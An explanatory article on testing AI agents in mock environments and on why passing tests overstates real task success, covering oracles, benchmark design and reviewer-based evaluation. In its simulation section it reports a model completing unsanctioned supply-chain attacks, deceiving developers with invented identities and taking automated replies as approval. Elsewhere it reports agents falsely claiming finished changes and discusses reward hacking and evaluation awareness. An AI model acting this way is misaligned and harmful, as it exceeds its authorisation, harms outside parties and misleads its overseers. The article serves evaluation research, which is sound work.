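# Testing AI agents in mock environments, and why a passing test does not establish task success

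## How an agent is tested in a mock environment

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs such as a booking system, a shell or a mail server. A typical call is "cancel order" followed by an order number. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another call, writes to the person it is working for, or stops. Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent therefore measures the model and this software together, and that a mistake at an early step can carry through all the later ones.

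Developers usually run an agent in a mock environment before letting it handle real orders or mail. A mock environment substitutes stand-ins for the tools, data and people the agent would deal with, so that the agent's actions have no outside effect.

The most obvious reason to test an agent in a mock environment is that its mistakes in a live one have real effects, such as sending or deleting someone's mail. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a test of office agents, cites a case in which an agent lost its safety instructions when software compressed its working text, and then deleted hundreds of emails. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at the business-telephone company Dialpad, adds that live services limit how many requests a client may send and that many have no separate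 copy for testing. Paid services also charge for use. A live system changes from day to day, so two agents tested a week apart face different tasks and their scores are hard to compare. Some situations worth testing are also rare. To see what an agent does when the payment service fails, a tester can build a mock that starts with that failure instead of waiting for a real one.

### Test doubles and the four kinds of mock

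Programmers had this problem long before language models. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, describes a program that should email someone when it cannot fill an order. Nobody wants to mail real customers during a test, so the programmer swaps in a pretend mail service. Following the software author Gerard Meszaros, Fowler calls any such replacement a test double, after the stunt double in films, and distinguishes five sorts:

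- A dummy fills a slot in the program and nothing ever uses it.
- A stub gives canned answers.
- A spy is a stub that also records how the program called it.
- A fake really works, but takes some shortcut that makes it unfit for live use, such as keeping its database in memory.
- A mock, strictly speaking, carries a list of the calls it should receive, and the test fails if the actual calls differ.

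In agent testing, "mock" is now used loosely for all of these. The strict sense still matters because it marks a choice about what to inspect. Suppose an order for 50 bottles goes to a warehouse that holds 50. State verification checks that the warehouse is empty afterwards. Behaviour verification checks the messages between the ordering and warehouse programs, which should be one request to check the stock followed by one to remove it. Agents can reach the same correct result by many routes, which is a good reason to check the state.

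Mock environments for agents differ mainly in where the reply to a tool call comes from. The simplest return a fixed reply, as a stub does, so a lookup of order 1001 returns "pending" whatever the agent has done. Fixed replies are easy to set up and repeatable, and they are good enough for a one-step question. They become wrong when the agent changes something, since the lookup still returns "pending" after a cancellation. Laskar and colleagues reject static replies for a similar reason. In company workflows, the right reply depends on who the customer is, which rules apply and what has already happened.

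Recorded replies are more realistic. *Weblica* (2026), a system for training web agents, records a website's traffic during one browsing session and later serves the stored response whenever the agent makes the same request. Because requests carry timestamps and session tokens that change at every visit, Weblica needs rules for each site to remove them before matching. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, is stricter. By default, its replay stops with an error if the agent makes a call that has no recorded response or if a recorded response goes unused. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a narrower use, in which a new model receives the exact tool results from an old investigation and the tester compares its conclusions with the old model's, step by step. All these methods have responses only for requests made during the original recording, so an agent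 that makes a different request, even a better one, gets no recorded response.

A working copy with its own state (a fake, in Meszaros's vocabulary) avoids that. Li and colleagues built copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, each with a small database behind it, so that when the agent shares a file and checks it again, the permissions have changed. They save a snapshot of the database before each task so that every run can start from the same point. To check the copies' accuracy, they captured requests and responses from real accounts and compared the copies' responses with them. This revealed 11 recurring classes of bug, since fixed, and 65 quirks of the real services that a careless copy would lack. Building copies this way takes a lot of manual work. *Gecko* (2026), which generates tool replies automatically, acknowledges that hand-written mocks are precise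 in the cases they were designed for, but argues that they are hard to extend to others.

The last option is to have a language model write the replies. Laskar and colleagues took 281 tools from Dialpad's production catalogue and prompted a model to answer calls to them in the right format, given the scenario and the history so far. The Snowglobe simulator in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) has no database. The model that plays the simulated persona in a conversation also answers the agent's tool calls, following consistency rules prepared in advance. With generated replies, nobody has to program each tool, but the replies may contradict one another. To address the risk that the same call in the same situation returns different results, *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) stores past calls and shows the simulator similar ones. *StableToolBench* (2024) combines generated replies with recordings.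 It first looks for a stored reply. If there is none and the real service is unavailable, a language model generates a reply, which is then stored.

### The check and the test oracle problem

A mock gives the agent somewhere to act, but the tester also needs a way to decide whether it acted correctly. Software testing has solved this second problem less well than the first. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle is trivial for a program that squares numbers, but for most programs nobody has written down the right output for every input. The difficulty of determining the right output is called the test oracle problem.

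Their definitions apply to agents almost unchanged. Here *D*(*a*) means that the oracle accepts run *a*, and *G*(*a*) means that run *a* is correct, as judged by an imaginary oracle that is always right. Then *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). An unsound check accepts runs in which the agent did not do the task (false passes), and an incomplete check rejects runs in which it did (false fails). Barr and colleagues hold that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete, and that a person is the last source of the right answer where the check cannot be automated.

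The usual check for agents that write code is a set of unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code and compare the result with a known answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported problems in public Python projects, a fix passes if the unit tests that used to fail now succeed and the rest still do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also describes fuzz testing, which feeds automatically generated inputs to the agent's code and to a reference version and compares the outputs.

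When the agent changes records, the check can compare final states. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by writing "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Li and colleagues inspect their databases in this way. On safety tasks, their scores can go below zero, so an agent that forwards a confidential file scores lower than one that does nothing.

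When a task ends in an answer, the test often compares the agent's reply with the expected text. It requires either the whole reply to match or only some part of it. Matching a part allows for different wording, but it also lets more wrong replies pass. If the expected answer is "54.04", then "The refund is not 54.04" passes, and so does a reply that lists every possible amount.

The last kind of check is a second language model that reads the transcript and marks it against a rubric. Laskar and colleagues used five of these judges alongside a rule-based check. The rules required the agent to call the necessary tools, recover from any call to a tool it did not have, and bring the conversation to an end. Ministral 8B, a small open model, satisfied the rules in 86.8% of conversations but passed the judges' assessment in only 10.8% on average. A gap is expected because the rules do not cover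 whether the customer got help. The judges were much more reliable at ranking agents than at measuring how often each one succeeded. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. Agreement on pass or fail between pairs of judges averaged 0.524 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

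### A worked example: τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set a pattern that customer-service tests still follow. Half of the benchmark is set in an airline and half in an invented online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In the shop, the agent cannot see the database but has 15 tools, seven of which change the data. Each tool is a Python function that always does the same thing given the same data and arguments.

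The agent also gets a written policy, and the tools enforce some of the rules in it. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order has not been delivered. Nothing in the software stops the agent from breaking the other rules.

In one task, a language model (GPT-4 in the original) plays a customer called Mei Davis, following a short instruction that the agent never sees. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The task is difficult because the policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order.

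In one possible correct run, the simulated Davis makes her request, in wording that varies from run to run. The agent asks for her name and postcode, finds her account with one tool and her order with another, and looks up the cheaper beds and chairs. It tells her that she would get back $54.04 from the return or save $41.64 through the exchanges. She chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, as the policy requires, and calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. She has nothing more to ask, so the model playing her emits a stop marker, which ends the conversation.

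The check has two parts. The task file lists the changes that a correct run makes to the database, in this case the single return. If the final database is identical to the one those changes would produce, *r*<sub>action</sub> is 1, and otherwise 0. If the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1, and otherwise 0. The score is the product,

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>,

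so the agent must get both right.

This method requires each task to have exactly one correct final database. If an instruction left out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name a different card each time, and an agent that made no mistakes would fail. So Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the transcript, made the wording more precise and tried again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and rechecked those the agent rarely or never passed.

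Because the conversation varies, a single pass is weak evidence even about the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs. If it passes *c* runs out of *n*, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes, and the reported figure is the average over tasks. GPT-4o, the best agent they tried in 2024, passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run and fewer than 25% on eight out of eight. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the arithmetic is as unforgiving as ever. Anthropic, which recommends the measure for agents that serve customers, works out that a 75% success rate per run gives about 42% for three in a row.

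Yao and colleagues say that *r* = 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient". An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the policy but leave the database in the same state. The test can also fail an agent wrongly, since one that wrote "54 dollars and 4 cents" would have told her the right amount but failed the text match. Zhu and colleagues later found more serious flaws in the airline tasks. Whether real customers behave like the simulated one is a separate question.

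Later benchmarks have used the same format to test newer models. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent, in a telecoms setting where the agent has to guide the customer through actions that the agent cannot take itself. *T1-Bench* (2026) keeps the simulated customer, the working tools and the fixed data, and applies them to a wider range of services.

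### Outcome validity and task validity

Zhu and colleagues name two properties that such a test needs. Outcome validity means that a run passes the check if and only if the agent did the task. Software testers would call such a check sound and complete. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure.

A task can be invalid in two ways. It can contain a shortcut that lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested, for example when the answers sit in a folder the agent can read. Li and colleagues run their agents under a restricted account to prevent this. A task can also be broken, so that agents with the ability fail, as would happen if the mock shop's return tool rejected valid credit cards. If a task has neither flaw, a pass shows that the agent has the ability, at least for the problem as set up in the mock.

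### From "it passed" to "it will do this job"

Suppose a shopkeeper learns that an agent passed the Davis task and a hundred others like it, and wants to let it handle real returns. That decision relies on five further claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

1. The check is sound. When it recorded a pass, the agent had done what the person setting the task wanted, and the comparison overlooked nothing important, such as a skipped confirmation.
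2. The mock resembles the world. The shop's real order system responds as the Python functions did, and its customers ask, dither and change their minds much as the simulated ones did. The usual word for this resemblance is fidelity.
3. The agent aims at the task. It is possible to obtain a pass by a route that does not do the task, which researchers call test gaming or reward hacking, and an agent inclined that way is of little use at a returns desk, pass or no pass.
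4. The agent acts the same outside the test. A model may recognise a test as a test, with or without saying so (this is evaluation awareness), and may behave differently when it does.
5. Real conditions are no more hostile than the test's. The Davis task is a benign test, meaning that nothing in it is trying to make the agent fail. Real shops deal with fraudsters, and a real email can contain a prompt injection, text that someone has placed there to redirect the agent.

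Running the same test more often does not help establish any of these claims. It measures more precisely how often the agent passes this check in this mock, which is useful, but it does not correct a check that is too lenient. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Testers can read a check by hand and compare a mock with the original system. A pass does not show what the agent was aiming at or whether it had recognised the test, so those claims need evidence about the model. How hostile the real shop will be depends on people who had no part in the test.

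## The case for mock environments: what they can reveal

There is a strong case for mock environments even though a pass does not establish those five claims. A mock lets a tester see what an agent did, repeat a situation as often as necessary, and create situations that would be too risky in a live system. These advantages help most with finding failures.

### Seeing what the agent changed

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* begins with a traveller who asks a support agent to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. Anyone who read only the conversation would think the agent had succeeded, and the traveller would discover the missing request at check-in.

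ThinkingBox is test software designed to catch this. For the quiet-room task, it loads invented records in which the special-requests field is empty and a support ticket is open. The agent can change those records only through the tools ThinkingBox provides. A language model plays the traveller and gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. When the conversation ends, the software reads the records through a separate channel that the agent cannot use, and checks that the preference is on the booking and the ticket is closed with the right resolution. The agent should also tell the traveller that the hotel cannot guarantee a quiet room. Because the agent could word this in many ways, a judge model answers a single yes-or-no question about whether the agent said it.

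Every run gets a fresh copy of the tools and records, which the software shuts down afterwards even if the run crashes. This lets a tester attribute the result to the agent. If the ticket is closed at the end, the agent closed it during this run. In a live booking system, a member of staff, another program, or the same agent an hour earlier might have closed it.

Fresh copies also make repetition cheap. With the data company Toloka, Microsoft wrote 507 tasks set in five fictional organisations, among them a retailer, a car insurer and an online bank. It ran 12 models on every task 20 times, which comes to about 122,000 runs. Three of the models show why one average is not enough:

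| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

On a single run, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 look the same. Over 20 runs, Kimi-K2.6 solved many more tasks at least once, while Opus was much more consistent on the tasks it could solve. A company that can verify each result and retry might prefer Kimi, but one that needs the same task done correctly every time would do better with Opus. Still, Opus passed all 20 runs on only about one task in seven, and even GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models, did so on only 128 of the 507 tasks.

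Repetition also exposes faults that a short trial would probably miss. If an agent fails a task in 5% of runs, 20 independent runs have a chance of 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, of showing the fault at least once. With 100 runs, the chance is more than 99%.

Because the software records every call and reply, a developer can also see where a run went wrong. Microsoft sorted the failed runs by main cause. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. In 12.1%, the agent made the wrong change. In 2.5%, it looked things up but never attempted the required change. This suggests that teaching these agents to recover from errors would help far more than reminding them to act.

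### Comparing agents on equal terms

In a live trial, two customer-service agents would take different calls, and the one with the easier callers would look better. Laskar and colleagues removed this source of error by having the same model, Gemma-4-31B, play the customer for all 17 agents they tested. The simulated customer had no tools, so the agent made every tool call in a transcript.

They also tried to make the situations typical of real work, starting with about 350,000 transcripts of real customer conversations from ten industries. A language model extracted the steps that human staff had taken, and a clustering program grouped similar sequences into 858 workflows. Automatic filtering reduced these to 130, and experts approved 80. A language model then generated 1,800 scenarios from these 80, with customers who might be efficient, frustrated or vague. The final benchmark has 500 of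 these scenarios.

A buyer would probably not have guessed that Qwen3.5-9B, an open model small enough for a company to run itself, would do better in this comparison than GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen3-14B. It passed 21.6% of scenarios on average across the judges, compared with 13.6% for GPT-5-mini and 14.4% for Qwen3-14B. The judges disagreed widely about how often each agent succeeded, but all five put Qwen3.5-9B ahead of the other two.

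Laskar and colleagues kept only scenarios for which GPT-5.5 could successfully generate a conversation. This is a sensible way to remove broken scenarios, but it also removes any sound ones that were too hard for GPT-5.5. The benchmark can therefore rank agents on the remaining scenarios, but it cannot show how they would handle the ones the filter removed.

### Why a failure tells more than a pass

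Suppose the quiet-room agent falsely reports a change in one run out of 20, and the mock's tools reply exactly as the hotel's would. That run proves that the agent can make this mistake, even though the other 19 show that the mistake is uncommon. A passing run proves only that the agent did not fail in that run.

One failing case is enough to show that an agent can fail, but passing a test can't show that it will never fail, because the test contains only some of the cases the agent will meet. Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary programs in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), writing that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

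The ThinkingBox results show that an agent's pass rate in one setting can be a poor guide to its pass rate in another. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 74.90% of its runs at the fictional retailer, the second-best result there, but 14.65% at the fictional car insurer.

Developers acknowledge that their own tests have limits. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest flagship model at the time. According to the note on that change, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

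In tests for dangerous capabilities, the asymmetry is reversed. One success proves that the agent has the capability, while a failure may only mean that it needed more time or better tools. In both kinds of test, a single example can establish that an agent can behave a certain way, but no number of examples can establish that it never does.

### When the mock causes the failure

A failure in a mock environment shows something about the agent only if the mock matches the real system in the ways that led to the failure. If a broken mock tool stops the agent, the tester has learned only about the tool. The agent may also make a mistake in response to something that could never happen in the real system.

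This problem is most serious when a language model invents the tool replies. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) introduced this method to the safety testing of agents with a system called ToolEmu. ToolEmu is one of the few such systems for which researchers estimated how many alarms were false.

ToolEmu needs only a written specification of each tool, covering its purpose, arguments, return values and possible errors. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 reads the specification, the call and the history of the run, then writes a plausible reply from the tool. A second version of the emulator also receives a description of what could go wrong in the task, and it creates circumstances that make a mistake more likely. For example, if the task is to free up disk space, it could fill a folder with files that look disposable but matter to their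 owner.

The users in these tests mean no harm, but their instructions leave out something important, and the agent may dangerously guess instead of asking. After the run, GPT-4 acts as the safety judge, using another prompt. It reads the whole run along with a list of possible risks, identifies any risky actions, and rates how likely and how serious the harm would be. A separate judge rates helpfulness, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would look ideal.

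Ruan and colleagues assembled 36 high-stakes tools and 144 test cases. According to the safety judge, even the safest agent they tried failed 23.9% of the time. The agents dated from 2023 and the cases were chosen to be risky, so the figure doesn't indicate how often an agent fails in everyday use. The more lasting result came from human reviewers, who examined the emulated runs and the judge's verdicts and concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged would also be failures in the real world.

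So about three in ten reported failures were false, either because the emulated situation was unrealistic or because the judge flagged harmless behaviour. The reports are still useful to someone trying to improve an agent, since ten of them contain about seven real problems and a person can read ten in an afternoon. They are a worse basis for publishing a failure rate, because the rate would include the false reports and leave out any failures the judge missed. Researchers have since measured more directly how closely emulated tools match real ones.

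Training results also provide evidence that invented tools have some value. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* describes small models that practised on 15,096 made-up tasks in which a language model played both the tools and the user. The trained models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, beat a 32-billion-parameter model on several agent benchmarks. The main ones, τ²-Bench and BFCL-V4, are also mock environments. The result shows that skills learned in one mock carry over to mocks built by other people, but it does not show that they carry over to live services.

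### Dangerous behaviour without victims

A simulation is most valuable when the behaviour under study would hurt someone, but it protects outsiders only if it is isolated from outside systems. In 2026, several tests of hacking ability affected people outside the test. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models were told during an evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also had an incident while running seven models on two practice networks, with 122 runs in all.

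AISI then studied the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the entire scenario, so the agent's actions could not affect real systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. In each scenario, the model's only task was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and AISI examined whether it would attack targets that were out of bounds.

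The simulation also let AISI start close to the moment it wanted to study. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), describes 90 scenarios that AISI used for measurement. Most began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces the earlier part of a long run when a model reaches its text limit. Such messages had played a part in AISI's own incident. Waiting for an agent to reach that point again in a live test would have been slow, and dangerous if it succeeded.

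GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI tightened the instructions to allow work only on certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

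For these tests, AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs designed to block such activity. AISI thinks they would likely have stopped much of what it saw. The 29.2% therefore measures how often the model completed an attack without the classifiers, and the rate for customers using the released product would be different.

It can be hard to separate an agent's mistakes from flaws in the mock environment. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor would probably have said no, so the lack of one may have contributed to some of these attacks. But Astra was still at fault, because it sometimes went ahead even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, and agents in real use also get automatic replies.

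A more serious doubt is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and acted differently because of it. AISI called this the main limitation of its results. After reading the transcripts and considering the earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The evidence supports this modest claim well, because other models had already done similar things to real targets in those incidents.

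By contrast, OpenAI reported that in its own tests Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results can be correct. Astra may behave better than Sol across ordinary coding work and worse in a long security test that has just resumed from a summary. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have had good reason to think Astra was safer everywhere, and would have needed a different mock environment to see where that might be wrong.

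### Faults that can be repaired

Builders of mock environments argue that, although critics can point to many defective tests, most of the faults found so far are construction faults that can be repaired. In a small example from Microsoft, a check that requires the agent to call four tools in a fixed order will reject an agent that sensibly looks at the support ticket first. The remedy is to check the final records instead. Li and colleagues repaired the bugs they found in their office copies, and AISI made its Astra simulation more realistic after early trials. Zhu and colleagues have written a checklist for finding such defects.

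Zero Energy, a practice network on which AISI published results in December 2026, is a larger example. It imitates a small company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models can discover a route by themselves. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, a configuration mistake had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended.

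Because of the mistake, the successful runs show only that the two Astra models can take over this network from a position partly inside it, not that they could have got that far from outside. AISI published the mistake along with the result, and plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test both starting positions separately. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, since that older model failed on the same range.

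Other differences between Zero Energy and a real company can't be fixed by correcting a setting. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that AISI pointed out. The network had no security team responding to the intrusion, no real users, none of the old equipment that accumulates in a working business, and no cloud services of the kind most organisations depend on. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well with the software running the mock. Builders can add many of these things with more resources, and each addition would make the next result easier to apply to a real company.

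The reply is weaker for faults and dangers that nobody has noticed. AISI could build its Astra scenarios because earlier agents had misbehaved in a similar way. In its conclusion in Help Net Security, AISI described past incidents as a valuable source of tests and called detecting failures with no precedent an urgent and open question.

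## The case for judging agents by accepted real work

In all of these tests, the tester decided in advance what counted as a correct result. Some researchers instead hold that an agent has done a job only if the person who receives the work would accept it. In their view, a scripted check covers only the part of the job that is easy to script.

A programmer can easily write a test that runs a function on 20 inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether the function's instructions are clear, or whether a colleague could safely change the code next year. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives documentation as an example of work that automatic tests can't easily judge. Test authors check what they can, so the score leaves out qualities such as clear instructions and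 code that is safe to change.

This matters partly because agents that do well on the checked part of a job may not do as well on the rest. According to METR, developers increasingly train models on exercises that a program can score, so the models may improve more at that kind of work than at other work. A benchmark made up of such work would then overstate how useful the models are, even if all its checks were accurate.

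### Code that passed its tests but still needed repair

In August 2025, METR compared the two standards on real programming work. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had already done these tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for their solutions. The agent couldn't see those tests, and its attempts passed them 38% of the time on average, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

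METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged whether the project could merge each one, meaning add it to the shared code, without substantial extra work. None was ready, but 11 had already failed the tests, so only the other four help show whether passing the tests means the work is usable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects require. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not correctly perform the main function of the task. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do the whole task.

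Faults in documentation and formatting were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed. This is consistent with the tests measuring a separate skill, but 15 attempts are too few to show it with any confidence.

The two projects also have unusually high standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them. A small company might have accepted some of the code that METR rejected. METR's staff judged the work and estimated the repair times, but they would not have had to maintain the code.

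### Asking the people who decide

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which the reviewers were the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Four active maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks.

Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. Those 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. Because false fails were rare in this sample, METR could concentrate on false passes.

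METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write them. The maintainers also did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a proposed change.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted long before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. Without this comparison, a reader might have blamed the agents for rejections that were partly due to the reviewers' inconsistency.

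To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate / 68%.

In METR's example, maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches. That is half the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, so the model's adjusted rate is 50%. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would get 100%. The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

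After METR corrected for inconsistent reviewing, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded from the corrected figures that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The correction is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be as low as 55%, and METR's margins of error do not account for this. Based on METR's averages, even a rate of 55% would leave a gap of about 16 points. Maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the project. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the correction too small.

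Most of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' decisions can't come from patches that needed only minor changes, such as those to suit a maintainer's taste. METR also asked the maintainers how much progress each patch made towards something they could merge. About 85% of the human patches scored 80% or more. When METR counted every agent patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half as high as on the tests.

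The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the reported problem, even though they passed tests meant to check that it was fixed. These reasons show differences between models that the test results did not. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches in the study (60, 61 and 63), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests could barely detect.

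METR also used the results to estimate how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged success. Both numbers are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate, but METR considers it well established that the tests overstate the length by a lot.

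The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a far larger margin of error, when the comparison is limited to models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

METR does not claim that the study shows a fixed limit on what agents can do, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The 24 points were therefore measured on older agents that got no feedback, using a benchmark with some tests that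 have since turned out to be defective. Still, anyone who read a 60% score on it as "this agent can resolve 60% of real problems" would have been badly wrong about these models, and could not have discovered the error from the score alone.

### Freelance work and the reasonable client

Scripted checks suit code better than most other work, because a script can at least run the code. In one project from the Remote Labor Index, a client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold, and nobody can write a unit test for whether the ring looks right.

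Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) contains 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that agents complete to this standard.

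When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Agents had a budget of up to $30 per project. The most common fault was amateurish work, and more than a third of the failed projects were incomplete, with problems such as missing files or videos that stopped too early.

The rate has risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Scale Labs, its partner on the index, lists the same figure. Clark (2026) reported 16.1% in *Import AI 464*, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, this early result covered only 218 of the 240 projects. By autumn, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic could produce passable work about a fifth of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI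 model ‘cheats’*.

Part of this rise comes from better working conditions for the agents. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a larger budget ($150 for Fable 5). It also added a second agent that reviewed each draft like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. The Center found that this review, which is similar to the chance to revise that METR's agents lacked, improved the results. It seems fair to let agents work this way, since their users can do the same, but the comparison with 2025 then reflects changes in both models and methods.

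The index also provides some of the best evidence for keeping people in the evaluation process. Another project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

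To save money, the Center built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

The Center's explanation is that judging such work requires the same skills as doing it. A judge that can't operate 3D software reliably will miss what is wrong with a 3D model. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. Similarly, the judges in Laskar and colleagues' customer-service benchmark agreed on the best agent but disagreed about how often it succeeded. A developer can use an automated judge of this kind to help check whether a new agent is better than the last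 one, but a client can't yet use it to estimate how much of the work will be usable.

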